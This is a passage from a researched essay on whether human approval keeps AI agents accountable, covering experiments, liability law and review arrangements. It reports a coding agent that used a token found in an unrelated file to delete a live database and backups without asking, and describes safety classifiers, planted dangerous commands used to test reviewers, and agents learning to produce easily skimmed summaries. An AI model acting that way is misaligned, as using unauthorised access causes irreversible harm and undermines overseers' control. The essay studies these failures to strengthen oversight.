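Across all participants, the label made no significant difference. But in companies that already listed agents on their charts, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had. They also asked for additional review about 44% more often and assigned more of the accountability to the AI and less to themselves. Wiles's abstract for a talk, *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026), reports little evidence of an effect in other companies.

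Both percentages are relative changes. If managers reviewing an AI tool's work caught 10 errors, those reviewing an AI employee's work would catch about 8.4. The baseline for the 44% increase is less clear. Krass reports that 98% of a control group asked for another review when it was free, and 45% when it had a cost. A share of 98% can't rise by 44%, so the baseline must be something else. If it is the 45%, the share would rise to about 65%.

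These managers found fewer errors themselves and passed more of the checking to somebody else, though asking for a second opinion can be a good response to doubtful work. Wiles told Dunham that the managers seemed to think the work was no longer their job. One manager said that when something goes wrong, colleagues ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made the mistake.

Several accounts of the experiment give a larger effect, 18%, including *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by team members Kropp, Bedard and colleagues. BCG's summary of the article adds that managers' own accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, while the share they attributed to the AI rose by 8. The researchers gave 16% in April, before the article, and again in the July paper, and none of the accounts explains the difference.

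BCG's summary and O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) both present the 18% as a result for managers in general. State of Brand, a marketing site, correctly limits it to companies with AI agents on their org charts. Omitting that limit matters more than the two-point difference between 18% and 16%. An effect of 16% in 23% of the sample and none in the rest would average less than 4%, which random variation could easily hide. The lack of an overall effect is therefore compatible with a real effect in this subgroup.

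The subgroup result could also be due to chance. If the subgroup made up 23% of the 813 responses, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. Testing ten independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The abstract of the trial's registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and escalation among the outcomes but doesn't mention this subgroup. Repeating the experiment with only such companies would show whether the effect is real.

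Even if the effect is real, putting an agent on the chart may not cause worse review. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but companies chose whether to list agents. Those that did may have better agents, or managers who trust AI more.

The result still counts against the claim that delegating tasks but not authority preserves accountability, because managers in each group had the same right to reject the work, the same evidence and the same time. A few words about the work's author may have weakened the sense of responsibility that the claim relies on. The researchers also describe AI employees as "treated as delegated producers rather than tools, but not monitored like human subordinates". The experiment didn't test Fuller's advice on defined roles and regular evaluation, so it doesn't refute that advice, but it is a reason to follow it without giving the agent a name and a place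 on the organization chart.

### Blame without control

After a serious failure, blame can also shift from the technology to the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In her use of the term, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

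The manager with nine seconds per payment is in this position. If the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, the manager will have approved 20 wrong ones after a day with 2,000 payments. An investigator who later spends an hour on one of them will see an invoice with an obvious discrepancy and the manager's name beside it, and the mistake will look careless. The approval log doesn't record the decisions that made the mistake likely, such as how many payments to send to one person and what to show on the screen.

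This is compatible with the experiment, in which managers shifted accountability to the AI, because the two can happen at different times. A manager may feel less responsible for an agent's work while reviewing it, and the company may still hold the manager responsible after something goes wrong. That would be especially bad, because the blame would come too late to make anyone check more carefully. No experiment seems to have followed the same people through both stages.

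Blame is fair only if the person could have acted differently. A finance director usually could have, because she can ask a junior accountant how a figure came about, and she chose how many accountants to hire. An employee whose company has given them six AI agents to oversee and a daily quota may have no control over what evidence they see or how much work they have to check.

### Every task needs some authority

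An agent needs some authority to do a task. To match invoices, it needs permission to open the mailbox and the accounting system, and it has to decide which order belongs to which invoice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as dividing up work and also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear limits and a way to establish trust. A company therefore has to choose how much authority to hand over, and the advice to delegate tasks but not authority doesn't help with that choice.

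Their framework ties the amount of authority an agent gets to the task. Two of the task characteristics they list are particularly useful here: how easily someone can verify the result and how completely someone can undo it. An agent can draft an email fairly freely because a draft is reversible, but it needs stricter limits on irreversible actions such as sending the email, making a trade or deleting a database. They add that where a mistake would have very serious consequences, monitoring the agent may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

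Tomašev and colleagues also borrow two ideas from research on human organisations. A "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. When agents delegate to one another, an instruction that is slightly wrong for the situation can pass down the chain because each agent only checks that nothing forbids it. An "authority gradient", a term from aviation, is a large difference in experience or rank that discourages people from speaking up. They apply it to agents that are reluctant to challenge a request.

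Both ideas may also apply to human approvers. A manager can stop thinking about routine payments, and may hesitate to contradict an agent that usually knows more. However, the framework is a proposal, and the paper's discussion of these ideas draws on research about people rather than tests of AI agents.

### The PocketOS deletion

The authority a company means to give an agent can differ from what the agent is technically able to do. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, discovered this in an incident that Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

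According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent then ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, without stopping to ask for help. It searched the code for a way to do this and found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send one command, which deleted the live customer database and the backups stored with it.

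A Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, and rental businesses lost access to their reservations and records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane gives a 30-hour timeline of the crisis. Railway later recovered the data and closed the loophole in its system, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

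PocketOS had delegated a task in a test environment. Nobody there had given the agent authority over live data. But its effective authority was larger:

effective authority = the agent's own permissions + the permissions of every credential it can find and use.

VPNCentral reports that someone had created the token for a routine purpose, but that it could be used to destroy infrastructure. An invoice agent would be in the same position if it were permitted only to draft payments but could find the password to the bank's portal in an old email.

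None of the conditions behind the finance director's signature held for this deletion. The agent didn't ask anyone for approval, and nine seconds was too short for anyone watching to understand what was happening and stop it. The consequences fell on PocketOS and its customers. Crane blamed the agent, Railway and an industry that, in his view, markets safety faster than it delivers it. He had an interest in blaming his suppliers, and much of the public record of the incident rests on his account. He also wrote that the agent had confessed in writing, but the agent faced no consequences for confessing and couldn't compensate anyone.

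A careless programmer could have done the same damage with that token, so the incident is partly an ordinary failure of access control. Agents make such failures more dangerous because they can search quickly for a way around an obstacle, as Claude did in most of the incidents Anthropic reported. A company therefore has to look at what the agent's credentials allow, rather than at its own policy, to establish what authority it has kept.

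### Who is liable

Under current US and EU law, an AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. Responsibility for its actions falls on companies and people, usually starting with the company that uses the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong information the airline's chatbot gave him about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that acts on a company's instructions.

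When an employee approves an agent's action that harms someone, the employer usually pays the victim, because employers are generally liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work. The employer can still discipline or dismiss the employee. The agent's developer may also be liable, depending on its contract with the company and on product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim under it, and they can't claim for data used for professional purposes, so a European company that lost its business data as PocketOS did would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

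Courts can also consider who made a decision in practice, not just who had formal authority. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. Lenders made the final decision on each loan, but the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority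 and support.

These rules require much more than a named approver. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch and no maximum number of agents per person. Making reviewers aware of bias may also achieve little, since the warning about discrimination made no detectable difference in the European Commission's experiment.

The rules also don't cover most office agents. Article 14 applies to high-risk uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment, so it would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays invoices or repairs code.

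The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. Until December 2027, a company that uses AI to screen applicants does not have to meet Article 14, although discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

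### The part of the claim that holds

A company that delegates tasks to an agent remains accountable to outsiders, whether or not an employee approves the agent's work. Air Canada, for example, was liable for its chatbot's answer although no employee had approved it. An approver therefore has to contribute something other than the company's liability to be worth the cost.

A person who approves an AI agent's work may help by explaining it and by preventing errors. Someone who has followed the work can tell a customer or a court why the company made a payment, and can change the process afterwards. Both explaining the work and preventing errors require the means to judge it, and keeping the right to approve the work doesn't guarantee those means. Without them, the approver is only a name on the record and someone to blame.

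Keeping the decision with a person therefore preserves accountability inside a company only if that person can see the relevant evidence, has time to use it, can stop the action before it does harm and expects to answer for the result. The agent's permissions also have to match the authority the company meant to give it. These conditions may all hold for a finance director with a few agents doing work she understands. They become less likely to hold with each additional agent and each task she couldn't have done herself.

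Companies can use their own records to help check whether a manager has real authority over an agent. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* observes that many organisations have named an owner for their AI but have no evidence that the owner's authority works in practice. If an agent gets 2% of payments wrong and a manager catches 40% of the errors, the manager should reject about 8 in every 1,000 payments, and the chance of rejecting none is about one in 3,000. A log of 1,000 approvals with no rejections would therefore suggest that the agent makes far fewer errors than the company thinks, or that the manager's authority is only formal.

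## Which arrangements improve oversight

A company whose reviewers approve almost everything can change what it asks them to approve, what it shows them and how much time it gives them. The best results so far come from having software do the routine checks and send people a few difficult cases, with evidence they can examine themselves. Giving reviewers detailed records of an agent's work or prompting them to think harder has helped less. Management writers often recommend organisational changes, such as naming an owner for each agent, but hardly anyone has tested them.

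### Approving only costly or irreversible actions

People who have to approve every step tend to stop reading the requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

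Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. A better test of care is to show users a command that everyone should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

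The decline fits the idea that people pay less attention after repeated requests. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so asking less often may not be enough. They also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than a developer with a live database.

Requiring approval only for risky actions gives people more time for each decision. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 10 of which could lose money or data. At 15 seconds each, reviewing all 200 takes 50 minutes. If only the 10 risky actions needed approval, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each in the same time.

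The difficulty is sorting the actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project need no approval, since the user can undo the edits. Most riskier actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, an AI model that judges whether the user authorised them. If it blocks an action, Claude tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. The classifier doesn't receive Claude's own explanations, so they can't influence its decisions.

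The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone.

This comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks ordinary ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

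Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the figures exclude unflagged sessions. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents can run longer without interruption. It still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

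These results support replacing many human approvals with an automatic check, but Anthropic didn't test how well people review when they see only the risky actions.

### Reviewing the plan

Reviewing a plan can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people take plans more seriously. But some users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, rather than because of an error.

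*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with an AI agent for everyday tasks, found that involving users in planning sometimes made the plan worse. Involving them while the agent carried out the plan significantly improved results in only one task, where the agent tended to choose the wrong travel itinerary and users could pick a better one.

In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the team testing agents had a related debate about how much of the method to specify in advance. A minimal prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that so much help could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability.

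A company has less reason to worry about giving its agents too much help, but the help costs money. In one small experiment at the laboratory, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt than with the minimal one, but the maximal prompt used more computing and so cost more to run. Detailed instructions also take time to write, and an employee who has to spell out every step may save little time by delegating the task.

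### Showing what the agent did

People reviewing an agent's finished work often have too much to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how to present an agent's record of its work. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard display, which lists the agent's steps alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer.

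The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work:

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried them out correctly. But participants used each display on different tasks, so some of the difference between displays may be due to how hard the errors were to find.

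For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking on a requirement or assumption took participants to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged some answers with this display and others with the standard one.

| Average result | Standard display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when they identified a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
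| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist only because participants rejected no right answers, compared with two with the standard display. In the reviewing formula, the checklist lowered f but left c at 54%. A difference of two judgements could easily be due to chance, and the estimates of time and confidence are also imprecise.

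Misplaced confidence may have risen because the checklists, which the researchers wrote by hand, followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. A checklist that independently tested each requirement might work better.

The researcher in Passi and Singh's fieldwork who plotted the positions of a fly's legs also made the next step easy to check. The agent had to classify each leg as planted or moving. A trained classifier might have worked, but he could see a simple speed threshold on a graph and check it against the data. Shading on the graph marked when the fly was walking, because leg movements mean something different during grooming.

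This kind of check is quick to read, but an expert has to design it for each task. Passi and Singh also recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. The linked checklist worked similarly and may have saved time, but it didn't help people find more errors.

### Making reviewers think first

Reviewers who see an AI's answer before forming their own may anchor on it. A "cognitive forcing function" interrupts this by making them think before they can proceed, for example by requiring them to record their own answer or give a reason for accepting the AI's.

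*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI, which explanations had failed to do, but didn't eliminate it. The guide also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the prompt.

Evidence on agents' plans is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth was not prompted to do either.

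In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, people prompted to examine assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those prompted to answer what-if questions, but they did not do significantly better than people with no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had significantly lower odds of judging the work accurately than the group with no prompt. These results are too inconsistent to support the researchers' recommendation of the assumptions prompt. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they like may not identify one that works.

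Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't always help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who recorded their own diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

An independent answer can also use up the time the AI saved. If a task takes 20 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to review, requiring an independent answer every time makes using the AI slower than working without it. Requiring one for a random tenth of tasks adds an average of 2 minutes per task, and the company can compare those answers with the AI's.

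### Letting an AI check first

An AI can check work first and pass only the cases it is unsure about to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was factually accurate.

The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority view of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had collected.

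People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Evidence without a verdict helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that revealed the AI's opinion made them less accurate.

Peng and colleagues proved that following the more confident partner can't guarantee a gain, but their theorem allowed for rules that learn from past cases. Jain and colleagues had records of past cases and used them to choose a confidence threshold. However, they measured the gain on the same sentences, so the improvement may be slightly smaller on new sentences.

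The arrangement also took a lot of human time. About 5.5 people rated each sentence, at roughly 25 ratings an hour. Rating the 280 difficult sentences would therefore take about 61 hours and, without the AI's evidence, produce about 30 more correct decisions than the AI alone. Two hours per extra correct decision would be too long to spend on trivial facts but reasonable for a large payment.

An AI can also do the searching and leave every decision to a person. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), using debt cases that a court decides without hearing from the debtor. Their AI checked each case against the legal requirements and linked its recommendations to passages in the court files. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the AI were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest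 on requirements that involved a lot of searching.

Unlike the most successful display at DeepMind, this one included the AI's recommendation. It may have worked because the reviewers could check each citation against the original document. Students who used the display did better than unaided students, but this comparison doesn't show whether they improved on the AI's own recommendations.

Using several different AI checkers can help, because they don't all miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information from the paper. He didn't count false alarms, so it is unclear how much time a person would spend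 dismissing them.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

To choose between these arrangements, a company needs to know how many errors its own reviewers catch. It can plant known errors among ordinary outputs and count how many the reviewers find, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of c is 40%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. The company could also estimate f by including outputs it knows are correct. Creating realistic errors takes time, and a planted error could slip into finished work.

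*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the result applies only to the kinds of error the company planted. Someone who spots every wrong amount on an invoice may still miss a fraudulent supplier.

Random audits can also reveal whether staff still understand the work they are responsible for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if a quarter of contributions would fail such an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. This is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that the audits improve understanding.

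It is also unclear whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful. In the experiment with hidden defects, a visible failure seemed to help people catch the next silent one, but the effect disappeared after one correct task. Planting errors regularly might keep people alert for longer, or it might teach them to look only for errors of that kind.

Even leading AI companies don't seem to publish tests of how reliably their human reviewers detect problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring this and finds no comparable public test so far. It also reports that AI monitors do most of the review of AI research and development work at these companies, and that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

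### When human help makes an agent more successful

Finding an error improves the result only if someone can correct it. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents respond to feedback, using 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers graded each agent's work against a list of requirements. If the work failed, the agent could try again with the freelancers' comments.

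| Model | Jobs completed on first attempt | Jobs completed after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

One round of feedback raised completion by 11 to 14 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. The freelancers also had a detailed list of requirements, which makes errors easier to find than in most offices. Current models would probably complete more jobs without help.

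Feedback took extra time, so Yi and colleagues calculated when it pays. The break-even value of a job is

extra cost ÷ increase in the chance of success.

If feedback costs $15 and raises the chance of success by 12 percentage points, it is worthwhile for jobs worth more than $125 ($15 / 0.12).

Stepping in during the work can produce a larger gain. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents using professional software, a person could take over from the agent in a code editor. On tasks at the second difficulty level, this raised the success rate of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. However, the person did part of the work, so the gain does not measure how much the agent improved.

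Waiting for the agent to ask for help worked much less well, because it rarely asked. *DeskCraft* (2026) found the same problem with two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6. Both did best when a person gave them a specific correction and worst on tasks with unclear goals, where they tended to guess instead of asking.

A rule can make an agent ask for help sooner, but this takes more of a person's time. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent played a crafting game and consulted an expert after a set number of failures. On a difficult task, raising that number from one to three cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%, but raising it further sharply reduced the success rate. On an easier task, the agent succeeded every time even when the limit was five failures. The right limit therefore depends on the task, and a company would have to find it by trial.

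### The case for less human review

Human reviewers can add less as models make fewer mistakes and automatic checks catch more of those that remain. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and Anthropic's classifier checks every command. At the rates in its experiment, a person would have to review about 175,000 commands to stop one dangerous command that the classifier had missed. This would take nearly 490 hours at 10 seconds per command. At $50 an hour, the review would be worth its cost only if the average dangerous command would do more than about $24,000 of damage.

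Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents weaken the people who oversee them by producing more than anyone can read, constantly asking for approval and taking away the practice that maintains their skills. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers' approvals may teach agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. The loop is plausible, but they don't present evidence that it has happened.

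They reply to three objections. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. Better tools will help, but they can't fix fatigue or a lack of expertise. Better-aligned models may need less oversight, but some of the training meant to align them relies on human judgements that can deteriorate.

The case for less human review is stronger where automatic checks don't depend on a reviewer's approval. For example, software can verify a calculation however tired the staff are. The case is also strong when the danger is visible in the action itself, as with a command to delete a database. It is weaker when a person knows something that is missing from the AI's records.

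Cutting back on human review may also be hard to reverse. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that as automatic checking improves, learning to check by hand becomes less worthwhile. A company could then save money for years but have few capable reviewers left when its automatic checks fail.

### Owners, agent managers and protected time

No trial seems to have tested whether the following organisational remedies help people oversee AI agents. Several address problems that the experiments have documented.

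| Recommended remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each agent | Nobody acts when something goes wrong | Time for the owner to do the job |
| An agent manager | Nobody tracks performance across agents | A new role or part of an existing one |
| Protected time for review | Rushed approval | Fewer finished tasks per employee |
| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue | Handovers and lost context |
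| Separating reviewers from those who benefit from approval | Pressure to approve | Involving a second person |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill | Slower work |

Naming an owner lets people know whom to call, but it helps only if that person can stop the agent. Passi and Singh therefore recommend deciding in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, inspect its records or require it to redo the work. A company can at least hold a rehearsal in which it asks the owner to stop an agent and times how long it takes.

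PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* reports on a February 2026 Harvard Business Review article that proposed an "agent manager" to set performance targets, monitor accuracy and bias, audit decisions and oversee retraining. The PYMNTS report gives no productivity figures to support its headline. The proposal also involves supervising agents as if they were employees, and Wiles and colleagues found that in some companies, describing an agent as an employee led managers to catch fewer errors.

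Agent managers would probably rely on dashboards, which Microsoft and Salesforce already sell. ParallelPilot, the tool for supervising several coding agents, made agents easier to track, but its test didn't measure whether developers caught more errors.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring the reviewers too. Reviewers who spend less time on each case but approve just as many, or who stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise, may no longer be reviewing properly. But this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know their employer is timing them can leave a page open without reading it.

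Protected time for review has the best indirect support. Staff at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied spend an average of four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company claiming the debt. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before the judgment.

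The law students who did the audit averaged 14.1 minutes per case. Their results suggest that four minutes is too short, but they also had detailed guidelines, and three of them assessed each case. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so an extra 10 minutes each would take about 5,000 hours. The court could first try the longer review on a random sample of cases and count how many more errors its staff find.
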